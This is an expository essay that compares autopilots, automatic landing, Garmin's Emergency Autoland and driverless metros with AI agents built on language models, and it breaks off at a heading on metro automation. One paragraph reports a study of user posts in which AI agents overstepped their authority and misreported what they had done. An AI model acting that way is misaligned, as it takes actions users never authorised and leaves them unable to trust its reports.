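# Autopilots, industrial automation and algorithmic trading as precedents for machines that act on our behalf

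## Machines that act without step-by-step human direction

Delegated machine action means a machine acting in the world under a standing instruction, with no human approving each step. The practice is older than the digital computer. Inventors were flying aircraft with automatic stabilisers by 1914, metro trains have driven themselves since 1968, and autopilots now land airliners in fog. In chemical plants, valves close automatically when the pressure passes a limit, and on stock exchanges, programs place orders far faster than a person could approve them. Once given its instruction, the machine may run for seconds or months, until someone changes the instruction or something stops the machine.

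Engineers and regulators managed the risks of autopilots, industrial automation and algorithmic trading with written limits, automatic shutdowns, certification before use and requirements that somebody keep watch. They had decades of accidents to learn from. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks for a user, have a much shorter record. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) dates OpenAI's first agent, Operator, which uses a web browser much as a person would, to January 2025. Some vocabulary is needed to ask precisely how much of the earlier rules applies to AI agents.

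### Between a tool and an open-ended agent

A tool acts only when someone uses it. A drill stops when its user releases the trigger, and a chatbot that drafts an email leaves the user to send it. Kolt classes that kind of AI as a tool, because people decide when to use it and for what narrow task, and calls AI agents "actors". Kolt also compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots. The comparison is loose, because Kolt's agents do much more than a real autopilot. An autopilot takes over the constant handling of the controls and does "nothing other than comply with the pilot's programming", according to *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

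An open-ended agent is an AI system that gets a goal in ordinary language and chooses its own steps and tools, with no fixed list of tasks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes agents, which have to interpret vague requests, from earlier automation, which works within a fixed set of actions and a predefined workflow. Delegated machine action covers everything from the thermostat upwards, so an open-ended agent working unattended is an extreme case of it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses "delegation" more narrowly, for tasks more complex than a system subroutine could handle, and includes a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. An autopilot holding altitude hardly qualifies by that standard, since the pilot stays responsible throughout.

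A single scale of independence is also not enough to compare all these machines. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents by four properties: autonomy, the ability to act without outside direction; efficacy, how directly a system can affect its surroundings; goal complexity, how far it can break up an objective and plan over long stretches; and generality, the range of different jobs it can do. A metro train can run all day with nobody on board, but all it can do is run along its line. A coding agent that stops for permission every two minutes is less autonomous than the train but far more general.

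### How a feedback controller works

Most of the older machines contain a feedback controller, which measures some quantity, compares it with a target, acts to shrink the difference, and then measures again. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the online companion to a textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, divides this loop into sensing, computation and actuation, and groups thermostats and cruise control with aircraft flight control. Peet's *Lecture 1*, from a control course at Arizona State University, starts with a person adjusting a shower, who turns the knob one way when the water is too cold and the other way when it is too hot. If the person turns the knob too fast, the temperature overshoots. A thermostat does the same job with a thermometer and a gas valve. Engineers call the desired temperature minus the measured one the error, and the thermostat's purpose is to drive the error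 to zero.

Some controllers never measure their results. A toaster on a timer stops after two minutes whatever the colour of the bread, which a control-engineering textbook from Pearson classes as open-loop control. The same textbook uses "regulator" for a system that holds an output steady against unpredictable disturbances. Altitude hold, a basic autopilot function, is a regulator.

Suppose a pilot levels off at 10,000 feet and presses the altitude button. In the system that Garmin's *Altitude Hold Mode (ALT)* (2026) describes, the autopilot takes the current altitude, to the nearest 10 feet, as its reference. It actually holds a barometric pressure, which it uses as a proxy for height. If a downdraught pushes the aircraft to 9,940 feet, the pressure sensor detects the change, the computer calculates the 60-foot error and how far the nose must rise, and servos (small electromechanical devices)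 move the control surfaces. The loop then repeats with a smaller error and a smaller correction.

How big should each correction be? One of the most common recipes is the PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

correction = *K*ₚ × error + *K*ᵢ × accumulated error + *K*d × rate of change of the error

The designer picks the three constants, the *K*s. In a made-up example, *K*ₚ is 0.05 degrees of nose-up pitch per foot, so an error of 60 feet produces a correction of 3 degrees. If *K*d is 0.1 and the aircraft is climbing back at 10 feet per second, the derivative term subtracts 1 degree, which helps the aircraft settle at its target instead of overshooting. The integral term corrects for lasting disturbances. If ice builds up and the aircraft permanently needs an extra degree of pitch, the proportional term can supply that degree only while there is an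 error of 20 feet, so on its own it would leave the aircraft 20 feet low. The integral term adds up the error over time, so its correction keeps growing until the error is gone.

Real autopilots are more elaborate than this. FBSwiki warns that feedback can make a system unstable and introduce sensor noise into its behaviour. With badly chosen constants, an aircraft would swing above and below its target altitude instead of settling on it.

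The autopilot calculates only from what is in its formula, which leaves out terrain and fuel. The FAA tells pilots that the autopilot will hold the altitude "until fuel starvation". Most of the autopilots in the FAA's chapter also cannot move the throttle. If the pilot levels off from a descent and forgets to restore cruising power, the autopilot keeps raising the nose to hold the altitude while the speed falls. Eventually the wing stalls, meaning it no longer produces enough lift to hold the aircraft up, though the altimeter shows the selected altitude almost until then.

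### Envelopes, safe states and redundancy

A controller therefore needs limits that are not part of its own calculations. The operating envelope is the set of stated conditions and limits within which a system may act. A lift plate that reads "8 persons, 630 kg" states part of one, and many lifts also enforce it and will not move when overloaded. With autopilots, the pilot has to respect some of the limits. Autopilots are certified for use only above a stated minimum height over the ground, and the manuals for many aircraft discourage or forbid altitude hold in moderate or severe turbulence. Some autopilots also disconnect automatically when rough air pushes the controls to certain limits.

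Switching off a machine's automation does not always make the situation safe. Some machines have a safe state, a condition they can reach quickly and in which they do no further harm. A lawnmower's blade stops when the operator lets go of the bar on the handle, and a train is usually safe standing still on the track. An aircraft in flight has no safe state it can reach as easily. The FAA advises pilots to disconnect an autopilot that does anything unexpected, and to know every method of disconnecting it, but someone must then fly the aircraft.

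Redundancy means having more than one way to do a necessary job, so that a single failure doesn't end it. A traveller with an early flight might set two alarm clocks, but if both are plugged into the same socket, one power cut will stop them both. People can also reduce redundancy without changing the equipment. In the early 1970s altitude alerts became compulsory on commercial jets, as a backup to the crew's own watch on the altimeter. The FAA credits the alerts with helping to reduce the number of altitude deviations. But incident reports showed that some pilots had stopped monitoring the altitude and were relying on the chime, which left them with only one safeguard.

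### How an agent built on a language model works

An AI agent also runs in a loop. Its central part is a language model, a program trained on a huge quantity of text to predict how a given text continues. The user supplies a goal, and the model writes a plan that splits it into smaller tasks. The model then writes a tool call, which is a request to use an outside program such as a search engine, a calendar or a payment service. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model uses that result to produce the next step, which may be another tool call, a revised plan or a question to the user. The cycle repeats until the task is finished or the agent reaches a preset limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as typically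 just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

The guide separates agents from what it calls workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the path and the language model only fills in particular steps. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps they will take. The programmer still controls which tools an agent has, so an agent with no payment tool can't pay for anything, at least not directly. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that an agent's tools define the set of actions open to it, while its autonomy depends on how someone has configured the system.

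*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) says that a model with tools and authority is taking part in a control loop. That seems right about the basic structure, since the model acts, observes the result and acts again. The resemblance is weaker when the result has to be compared with the goal. An autopilot holding altitude subtracts one number from another by a rule that an engineer fixed years earlier. In an agent, the language model has to judge whether a page of search results brings the user's goal any closer, and there may be no number that expresses the error.

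### "Hold 10,000 feet" and "arrange my trip"

People now give machines both of these instructions. In September 2026 Booking.com introduced Lola, an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*).

The altitude instruction specifies one quantity in one unit and stands until the pilot changes it, whereas the trip instruction leaves nearly everything out. In Kolt's example, a request for an overseas holiday, the agent has to research destinations, weigh them against the person's tastes and budget, draw up an itinerary, book flights and rooms, obtain a visa and make arrangements for the household while its owner is away, none of which the user mentioned. Mittal and colleagues consider this gap unavoidable because people delegate in short, underspecified requests, which leave the agent to decide how to do the task. A user could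 write a fuller brief, but one that covered every contingency might take about as long as booking the trip.

The machines differ just as much in what they can control. Altitude hold moves the pitch controls and, on most autopilots, the trim. The installation sets that limit, and no instruction from the pilot can extend it to the radio or the doors. A booking agent needs the customer's personal information and payment credentials, as CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* notes, and these can be used for far more than booking a flight. United announced its ban on 11 November 2026. The risks listed in its statement, quoted in Vasile (2026), *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers*, included unintended purchases, account changes and the spending of frequent-flyer miles. The airline also said it believes passengers must confirm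 in person that their bags contain no explosives or other banned items.

Designers can limit this reach. The day after United's announcement, Travelport, Mastercard and two partner companies said that an AI agent had completed a live flight purchase, from search to ticket. The card number never reached the agent, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). The user approved the exact booking and price before payment, and the payment could go through only if the transaction matched that approval. This is a partial retreat from delegation, because a person again has to approve the spending. The purchase was a demonstration, and the companies disclosed neither the airline nor the fare.

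Holding altitude and booking a trip also differ in how easily people can check the result. The altimeter immediately shows everyone in the cockpit whether the autopilot is holding altitude, though, as the stall demonstrates, the pilot ought to care about more than that. For a trip, some checks are nearly as simple, such as whether the ticket exists and the total is under budget. But whether it was the right trip depends on the traveller, who may find out only on arrival.

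Mittal and colleagues looked for cases in which an AI agent carried out a task in ways its user had not expected. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities where people discuss AI agents, identified 4,367 that described such a failure, and sorted the failures into 23 kinds, including agents overstepping their authority and misreporting what they had done. In a follow-up study with 73 experienced users, the failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. The Reddit counts are a poor measure of how common these failures are, and the study doesn't use them that way, because much of the sample comes from coding forums and annoyed people post more than contented ones. Mittal and colleagues also cite work by Pochampally and colleagues on "delegation regret", which has no obvious equivalent in an autopilot function such as altitude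 hold. Users often regretted handing over a task when the agent had gone beyond what they meant to authorise, even if the result was successful.

### Good controls or narrow tasks

Where the older controls worked, there are two possible explanations. Perhaps they were simply good controls. A limit that a separate device enforces, a quick route to a harmless condition and a backup that fails independently might help with almost any machine. Or perhaps the tasks were narrow. Engineers could write down the permitted conditions because there were few of them, and could see on a dial when something had gone wrong. In that case the controls worked largely because of the jobs they governed, and the same devices might do much less to control an agent with a vague goal and access to a credit card.

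Both explanations, the controls and the narrowness of the tasks, could be partly true. They are hard to separate because engineers seem to have automated most tasks only after finding a way to specify them, so good controls and narrow tasks usually arrived together. The most informative cases are probably those where a narrow task went badly wrong with its controls in place, as happened more than once with trading algorithms, or where a control kept working after the task had widened. If the controls were responsible for the earlier successes, developers can try to build equivalents around agents as they are, but if narrowness was responsible, they may have to reduce the agent's job until someone can specify its operating limits.

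## Autopilots from stabilisers to automatic landing, 1914 to 2025

Pilots handed flying over to autopilots one function at a time. The first stabilisers kept an aircraft level, later autopilots held a course for hours and followed radio beams towards a runway, and landing came last. Each step left a pilot less time to correct a fault, so developers needed better evidence that faults would be rare.

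On 18 June 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic stabiliser in a flying boat over the Seine, near Paris. A spinning gyroscope keeps its orientation while the aircraft tilts around it, so the angle between them shows how far the aircraft has tilted. Sperry's device moved the control surfaces to reduce that angle. Sperry flew past the spectators with both hands in the air. A mechanic also climbed out onto a wing, and the stabiliser kept his weight from rolling the aircraft.

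On 31 December 1913 Orville Wright used an automatic stabiliser to fly seven circuits of an Ohio field with his hands above his head, though Sperry usually gets the credit for the first autopilot. Wright's stabiliser detected tilt with pendulums. A pendulum swings outwards in a turn, so it is a poor guide to which way is down, and gyroscopes soon replaced it.

Both men demonstrated their devices in public, with their hands close to the controls. For a stabiliser, that was probably enough proof, since the pilot could take over again at once. The same was largely true of the long-distance autopilots of the 1930s. Wiley Post, who flew round the world alone in July 1933, used a Sperry autopilot to rest on the long legs and had to stop for repairs when it broke down. A failure in cruise was a nuisance, but he had thousands of feet of height in which to deal with it.

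In September 1947 a US Air Force C-54 transport flew from Newfoundland to Brize Norton in England under automatic control, including take-off and landing, while its crew watched. The flight showed that existing equipment could fly a whole trip, but it revealed almost nothing about how often the equipment would fail, which an airline would have needed to know before carrying passengers that way.

### Following a radio beam

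To land, an autopilot needs a measurement of where the runway is. The instrument landing system (ILS), which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopted in 1948, provides this using two transmitters on the ground. One, called the localiser, marks the runway's centreline, and the other marks the glide path, a descent of about three degrees. Each sends out two overlapping signals that carry different tones. When the aircraft receives both tones at equal strength, it is on the correct line. Otherwise, the difference in strength shows which way it has strayed and roughly how far. Once engineers had connected the receiver to the autopilot, the autopilot could use this difference as the error in a feedback loop and follow a path to the runway. The aircraft then depended on ground equipment that somebody else maintained.

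The early beams were not accurate enough near the ground, where aircraft also have little room to correct. On a three-degree path, an aircraft at 300 feet is about 6,000 feet from touchdown. If a small sideways correction takes 10 seconds at 180 knots, it uses about 3,000 feet, half the remaining distance. At 100 feet, only about 2,000 feet remain, too little for the same correction. Automatic approaches therefore ended at 150 to 200 feet, and the pilot landed by eye or, in fog, diverted to another airport.

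Fog closed British airports so often that the government set up a research group, the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU), in 1945 and 1946. *Automatic Blind Landing* (Taylor, 1945) explained why the unit was putting automatic landing first, and called it "a long term attack". The fullest first-hand account is *The development of Automatic Landing* (Easson, 2011), a history posted on a pilots' forum by Roy Easson, who worked at the unit from 1955 to 1958. According to Easson, the unit kept the instrument landing system (ILS) for the approach and added two sources of guidance for the last part. A magnetic "leader cable" laid on the ground gave sideways guidance. A radio altimeter measured height by bouncing a radio signal off the ground, and could resolve differences of 2 feet.

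Others made automatic landings before BLEU. A US Army team made one in 1937, and early in 1945 a Boeing 247 landed automatically at Defford in England, in complete darkness with the runway lights obscured by the blackout. The Boeing descended slowly enough, and at a shallow enough angle, to fly straight onto the ground, which a heavy airliner can't do. Easson gives 3 July 1950 as the accepted date for the first demonstration of BLEU's entire system, including automatic throttle, in a small de Havilland Devon. A much larger aircraft, the Vickers Varsity, followed in November 1954.

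### From 300 feet to the runway

In October 1958 the Blind Landing Experimental Unit invited newsreel companies to watch a demonstration. Its two-page brief for the visitors, *B.L.E.U. Demonstration* (1958), sets out the sequence of events, with heights.

The pilot positions the aircraft and engages the approach equipment. The autopilot turns onto the extended centreline and holds a constant barometric height until it meets the glide path, which it follows down. Once the descent is steady, the pilot selects "automatic landing" and then only watches the instruments. At about 300 feet an automatic switch engages the landing system. Because the glide-path beam becomes unreliable close to the ground, the systems used in airliners stopped following it at around 200 feet and held the rate of descent they had established over the previous few seconds.

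Then comes the flare, in which the aircraft raises its nose to slow the descent. An airliner on a three-degree path sinks at about 12 feet per second, too fast for a comfortable landing or, in bad cases, for the undercarriage. The radio altimeter triggers the flare at around 50 feet. One simple rule for the autopilot makes the rate of descent depend on the height, as in this made-up example:

rate of descent = height ÷ 5 + 2

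At 50 feet the rule gives a sink rate of 12 feet per second, so the flare begins without a jolt. The rate falls to 7 at 25 feet and to 2 at the runway, for a gentle but definite touchdown. Without the final 2 feet per second, the aircraft would sink more and more slowly and float along the runway.

The automatic throttle closes during the flare. In a crosswind the aircraft approaches with its nose turned slightly into the wind, so at about 20 feet the autopilot lines it up with the runway to avoid a sideways load on the wheels. In 1958 the pilot took over at touchdown and steered by instruments. Later systems also handled the roll-out, using the localiser signal to steer with the rudder while separate equipment applied the brakes. The rudder becomes less effective as the aircraft slows, so on many types the pilot still has to steer with the nosewheel at the end of the roll-out.

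Easson did most of the experimental flying in one of the unit's jets, a Canberra. According to his logbook, the nose wheel tended to touch down first in the early landings. By June 1958 he was writing "not bad", and on 20 August he wrote "hands and feet off".

### One fatal accident in ten million landings

The unit's superintendent reported that the single-channel system landed much more accurately in all weathers than pilots did in good visibility. *Blind Landing* (Charnley, 1959) named safety and reliability as the outstanding problem for airline use. An autopilot that was more precise than a pilot on every ordinary landing could still be unacceptable if a fault pushed the nose down at 40 feet once in a few thousand landings.

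Britain's Air Registration Board, which certified aircraft, settled on a risk of less than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings. The usual explanation is that about one ordinary landing in a million then ended in a fatal accident, and the board wanted the new equipment to add no more than a tenth to that risk. The board published a working document on automatic landing in 1961, but in 1968 it still kept its requirements in drafts and technical notes because it did not want to invent arbitrary rules for something so new. Regulators later applied the same reasoning to failures in every part of an aircraft.

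Nobody could prove a failure rate as low as one in ten million by landing aircraft. BLEU had made over 2,000 automatic landings by October 1958, and Hansard (1962) records the Minister of Aviation telling Parliament that the total had passed 10,000, all of them safe. If *n* trials produce no failures, a standard statistical rule puts the true failure rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Ten thousand safe landings therefore support a rate below about one in 3,300. Reaching one in ten million would take 30 million landings without an accident, 600 times as many as the Trident airliner had made in service by 1980. Even the 10,000 figure overstates the equipment's reliability, because pilots on board could step in.

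Engineers therefore had to calculate most of the answer. They measured how often each component failed, worked out which combinations of failures would be fatal, and added up the probabilities. They used test landings to measure how widely the touchdown points scattered when everything worked.

The calculation depends heavily on the number of channels. A channel is a set of sensors, computers and actuators that can do the job on its own. With a single channel, a fault may move a control surface fully one way before the pilot can react. A duplex system compares two channels. If they disagree, it cannot identify the faulty one, so it disconnects both and leaves the aircraft in trim for the pilot to fly. This is called fail-passive, and it is safe only if the pilot can see enough to land or has room to climb away. A triplex system can identify a faulty channel by comparing it with the other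 two, then land using those two, which makes it fail-operational.

To illustrate the benefit of the extra channels, suppose that one channel fails on average once in 10,000 hours, and that a failure is dangerous only in the last 30 seconds.

- One channel fails during a landing with probability 10⁻⁴ × 30/3600, or about 8 × 10⁻⁷. If every such failure were fatal, the system would miss the target of 10⁻⁷ by a factor of eight.
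- With three channels, all healthy at the start, there are three possible pairs, so two independent failures occur with probability 3 × (8.3 × 10⁻⁷)², or about 2 × 10⁻¹².

The second figure is so small that its assumptions matter more than the arithmetic. If one channel could fail unnoticed at any time in a ten-hour flight, the probability of losing a second one during the landing would rise to about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so these systems test themselves before the landing begins. The assumption that channels fail independently is more doubtful. If only one fault in a hundred had a cause that disabled every channel, such as a design error or a shared power supply, all three would fail in about 8 × 10⁻⁹ of landings. That is some 4,000 times the rate calculated for independent failures, and adding a fourth channel would not reduce it.

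The radio beam is also common to every channel. *The development of Automatic Landing* includes one contributor's account, given decades later, of a demonstration flight into Doha in a Lockheed TriStar. The pilots showed off by resting their hands on top of the instrument panel until after touchdown. A new hangar had put a kink in the localiser beam, known to all the local pilots. When the aircraft reached the kink, it began to yaw and roll more and more violently, and the pilots' four hands "disappeared from the coaming so fast that they were a blur". The events described could have happened without any faulty equipment on the aircraft.

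Redundancy also makes a system more likely to be out of service. The Vickers VC10 used two channels, each with its own monitor, so it in effect carried four of everything, and all four had to work before the aircraft could land in the worst visibility. Another contributor to the thread quotes the memoir of an avionics engineer at BOAC, which flew the VC10. The engineer calculated that on average at most one aircraft in the fleet would qualify, and only half the time. The manufacturer checked the calculation and replied that it had left out the wiring, which made the result slightly worse. The crews also mistrusted the system and preferred to stay in practice at landing by hand. Easson puts the VC10's total at 3,500 automatic landings before BOAC curtailed their use in 1974.

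### Which airliner was first

The Trident, built by Hawker Siddeley for British European Airways (BEA), used three channels with no common elements. At first the channels disconnected needlessly, until engineers loosened the tolerance between them. BEA introduced the system in stages. On 10 June 1965 a Trident arrived at Heathrow from Paris with 80 passengers, and the FAST Museum, an aviation museum at Farnborough, counts this as the first automatic landing by an airliner in scheduled service. *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), a trade journal notice from the time, more exactly describes the passengers as the first to experience an "Autoflare" landing, made with a duplex system that the Air Registration Board had approved a week earlier. In an autoflare landing the pilot, with the runway in sight, kept the wings level and steered by hand, while the autopilot controlled only the pitch. A fail-passive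 duplex system was sufficient because the pilot was already controlling roll and direction.

The first landing in real fog is harder to date. The museum dates the first "genuinely 'blind' landing" with passengers to 4 November 1966. Some accounts put it exactly two years earlier, which can't be right if the board did not approve even the automatic flare until June 1965. The 1966 date is also questionable, since the Trident had no certificate for low-visibility landings until 1968. The flight may have been a trial that later writers took for a scheduled service. Experimental aircraft had already landed in such weather. Stewart's *Fog Landings for Airliners* describes a Varsity landing itself at London Airport in 1963, on a day when near-zero visibility had stopped the airlines, and complains that "precious little has been done for the ordinary aircraft user".

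Publicity also claimed more than aircraft were certified to do. British Movietone News' *Autoland* (1968) showed a VC10 landing automatically in London and promised that jetliners with this equipment could operate "in nil visibility", but the VC10 never qualified to do so.

The French Caravelle qualified for automatic landing in very low visibility on 28 December 1968, and on 9 January 1969 an Air Inter Caravelle from Lyon landed in fog at Orly with passengers. This has a better claim than the Trident's landings to be the first certified landing of this kind, as the Trident did not reach the same category until 1972. According to Easson, the Caravelle had a single channel with the pilot as backup, and he suggests that this simplicity may explain why it was approved earlier. The British system was meant to keep working after a failure without the pilot's help, which took longer to build and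 prove. The American authorities had also preferred to keep the pilot flying, with better instruments, but they changed their minds after the FAA sent a Douglas DC-7 to Bedford in 1961 to try the BLEU system.

### Landing categories cover the aircraft, the airport and the crew

Certification for low visibility specifies how little the pilot may be able to see, using two measurements. The decision height is the height at which the pilot must see the runway or its lights, or else climb away, and the runway visual range is how far along the runway a pilot can see. Under ICAO's current definitions, Category I allows a decision height down to 200 feet and a visual range of at least 550 metres. Category II goes down to 100 feet and 300 metres, and Category III covers everything below that. The visual range limit for Category II was once stricter. MiGFlug's *Hawker Siddeley Trident* gives 100 feet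 and 400 metres for the Trident's first Category II operations. In Category III, fail-passive aircraft normally still need a decision height, often 50 feet, so that a pilot has seen the runway before relying on the system to touch down. Fail-operational aircraft may land without a decision height.

A landing category sets requirements for the airport and crew as well as the aircraft. The airport needs a sufficiently accurate ILS and has to protect its signal, because a taxiing aircraft can reflect the localiser beam and bend it. Controllers therefore leave bigger gaps between arrivals. When fog covered Heathrow in December 2006, landings fell from about 60 an hour to 30, although most of the aircraft were equipped to land automatically. The crew must have trained for these landings and for failures in the air and on the ground. If the aircraft, airport or crew doesn't meet the requirements,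 the flight has to use a less demanding category or go elsewhere.

Crosswind and equipment faults, as well as visibility, limit when an aircraft can land automatically. A Boeing 747-400 may do so in a crosswind of up to 25 knots, but the limit is 5 knots with one engine out. If a fault removes the system's redundancy while the aircraft is above the decision height, the crew must accept a higher minimum or go around. Below that height, a fail-operational system completes the landing with the equipment that still works.

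European certification rules also limit where an aircraft may touch down. Applicants must show that, on average, no more than one landing in a million will touch down within 60 metres of the start of the runway, and no more than one in a million with the outer wheels over 21 metres from the centreline. The limit is one in 100,000 when one condition, such as the wind, is held at its worst permitted value. Applicants show this mostly by simulating large numbers of landings, then use flight tests to check that the simulation is accurate. This is possible because a few numbers are enough to describe a touchdown, and engineers know fairly well how wind, weight and beam errors vary.

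### Garmin's Emergency Autoland

In 2020 the avionics company Garmin won approval for Emergency Autoland, a system designed to land small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. The Air Current, an aviation news service, traces the idea to a 1999 accident in which a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew before crashing.

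Anyone on board can start Emergency Autoland by pressing a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot has not touched anything for some time, or after sustained use of a related function that automatically takes the aircraft to a lower altitude when cabin pressure is lost. The software then levels the wings, or climbs if there is high ground nearby, and chooses an airport by comparing runway dimensions, wind, rain and other factors. It plans a route around terrain and bad weather, broadcasts its intentions by radio, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. Airliner systems leave the choice of destination to the crew. The software cannot break off a landing and go around. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) reports that Garmin's website also excludes mechanical trouble, fuel exhaustion and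 jammed controls.

Regulators accepted a lower standard of reliability for Garmin's system than for an airliner's, because the flight would probably end in a crash without the system. Neither Garmin nor the FAA has disclosed that standard. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that double or triple redundancy would have put the product out of reach for small aircraft. Garmin had made roughly 800 test landings by the time of certification. Even if all of them succeeded, those landings alone could only show that the failure rate was below about one in 270, although Garmin also had to analyse possible failures. Those odds would be excellent for passengers whose pilot has collapsed, but a fit crew would have little reason to accept them on an ordinary day. The flight manual for the Beechcraft King Air B200 accordingly limits the system to emergencies caused by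 pilot incapacitation.

The first use in a real emergency, on 20 December 2025, did not fit that assumption. A King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the automatic descent and then Autoland engaged by themselves. Both pilots were conscious, and either could have disconnected it. According to a statement by the operator's chief executive in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, the crew left it on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains, did not know why the pressure had gone, and could not keep only part of the system on.

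Meanwhile the aircraft's synthetic voice kept transmitting "pilot incapacitation" to the control tower, with the distance to the airport and the minutes until landing. The software had detected low cabin pressure, which its designers had assumed would mean an incapacitated crew, but it had no measurement of whether anyone was unconscious. The pilots could not easily correct the message because Autoland controlled the radios. Another pilot in the area recorded one of the crew saying that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency. The tower controller described the aircraft as having no radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and flew home the next day.

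Garmin had designed the cockpit display mainly for frightened passengers, to keep them away from the controls, and had given less thought to what a conscious pilot would need. The flight manual does not mention that the system can't go around, which a crew deciding whether to leave it engaged would surely want to know. The Air Current judged that if the landing had gone wrong, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed, whether or not they had the information to supervise the system properly. Under American rules, the pilot in command remains responsible for the flight and may break any rule to the extent an emergency requires. The operator relied on that authority to defend the crew's decision.

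The FAA opened an investigation, and the National Transportation Safety Board began gathering information to decide whether to open its own. Neither appears to have published any findings by early December 2026. The system was installed on about 1,700 aircraft at the time of the Colorado landing and on more than 2,500 in October 2026. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reported that it had also reached its first twin-engine jets. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) noted that same month that there had been only one recorded activation in a real emergency, and that the pilots had been able to fly on that occasion.

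## Driverless metros since 1968

A metro train runs on a track that the railway owns and can fence off, and it can usually stop when something goes wrong. Even so, full automation took time. London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves and an operator in the cab, and the first line with nobody on board opened thirteen years later. Starting and stopping the train was the easier part of the driver's job to automate. Handling doors, people on the track and emergencies took longer, and railways did it largely by rebuilding the line to suit driverless trains.

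On the Victoria line, which opened in September 1968, the operator closed the doors and pressed two start buttons. The train then accelerated, ran to the next station and stopped at the platform by itself. It could move only while it received coded electrical pulses from the rails, and the brakes came on if the pulses stopped. The operator watched the track and could drive slowly by hand after a failure.

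The first fully automated line opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981, according to Rail UK. Lille, in northern France, followed in 1983, with doors along the platform edges that open only when a train is standing there. Engineers had designed both lines for driverless trains. Converting an old line is harder. Line 1 in Paris dates from 1900, and for about a year from late 2011 its driverless trains shared the track with the last driven trains. Paris finished converting Line 4 around the end of 2023, and Madrid is now automating its Line 6. A conversion needs new signalling, new or heavily modified trains, and barriers at every station. The International Railway Journal reports an estimate by the public-transport association UITP that an operator can recover the cost within a decade if the old equipment was due for replacement anyway.

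UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), the latest full count, reports that 60 cities had at least one fully automated metro line at the end of 2023. These lines covered 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metro length, and made up 14% of its 831 metro lines, or about 115. Five years earlier, UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) had counted 64 lines and 1,026 km. Another study UITP worked on, described by Rollingstock World, gives only 1,686 km for 2023, probably because it defines a metro more narrowly. Neither 2023 figure includes Riyadh's six automated lines (176 km), which opened later.

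### Protection, driving and supervision

A driverless line uses three automatic systems, and a railway can have one without the others. Automatic train protection enforces a safe speed and a safe distance from the train ahead, even when a person is driving. Automatic train operation drives the train. Automatic train supervision sets routes and keeps trains to the timetable.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains how train protection, driving and scheduling fit together in Washington's Metro. The driving system follows the lowest of three speeds: the protection limit, the speed that suits the timetable, and the speed from which the train can stop at the next platform. Controllers can change the timetable speed but not the protection limit. A bad scheduling decision can therefore make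 a train late, but it can't by itself send the train too close to the one in front.

An international standard ranks lines by grade of automation (GoA), from 0 to 4. Unlike many other automation scales, it goes through the job task by task:

| Task | GoA0 | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance and speed | Driver, following signals | Driver, with automatic enforcement | System | System | System |
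| Accelerating and braking | Driver | Driver | System | System | System |
| Watching for people and obstacles | Driver | Driver | Driver | System | System |
| Closing doors and starting safely | Driver | Driver | Driver | Attendant or system | System |
| Dealing with emergencies | Driver | Driver | Driver | Attendant | System and control room |
| Staff needed on board | Driver | Driver | Driver | Attendant | None |

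The Victoria line opened at GoA2. London's Docklands Light Railway is GoA3, with an attendant who works the doors and can be anywhere on the train. Unlike a GoA2 driver, the attendant doesn't watch the track, so the railway needs another way to keep it clear.

A train's grade of automation can also change during the day. At the time of the NTSB's report, a Washington operator could select automatic driving, manual driving with speed protection or, if equipment had failed, manual driving with no protection. These correspond roughly to GoA2, GoA1 and GoA0.

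### How much clear track a train needs

To enforce a safe distance, the protection system has to work out how far a train will travel before it stops. Suppose the train is doing 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, and its brakes are guaranteed to slow it by at least 1 metre per second every second. The braking distance is the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration:

22.2² ÷ (2 × 1) ≈ 247 metres

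If the brakes take two seconds to engage, the train covers another 44 metres, so it needs 291 metres of clear track. The guaranteed braking rate has to hold even with wet rails or a weak brake, so most stops will be shorter. If the operator could guarantee only 0.8 metres per second squared, the total would rise to about 353 metres.

The system can also reverse the calculation to find the highest permissible speed for the length of clear track ahead. With 100 metres clear and the same brakes and delay, that speed is about 44 km/h. Real systems add a margin for errors in the measured position and speed.

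All this depends on knowing where the next train is. Older systems divide the line into blocks and detect only which block a train is in. Washington's blocks ranged from 39 to 1,565 feet (12 to 477 metres), and the protection system had to treat a whole block as occupied even if only the last carriage was still in it. On many newer lines, trains report their positions continuously by radio, so they can safely run closer together.

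### Changing the railway to suit the train

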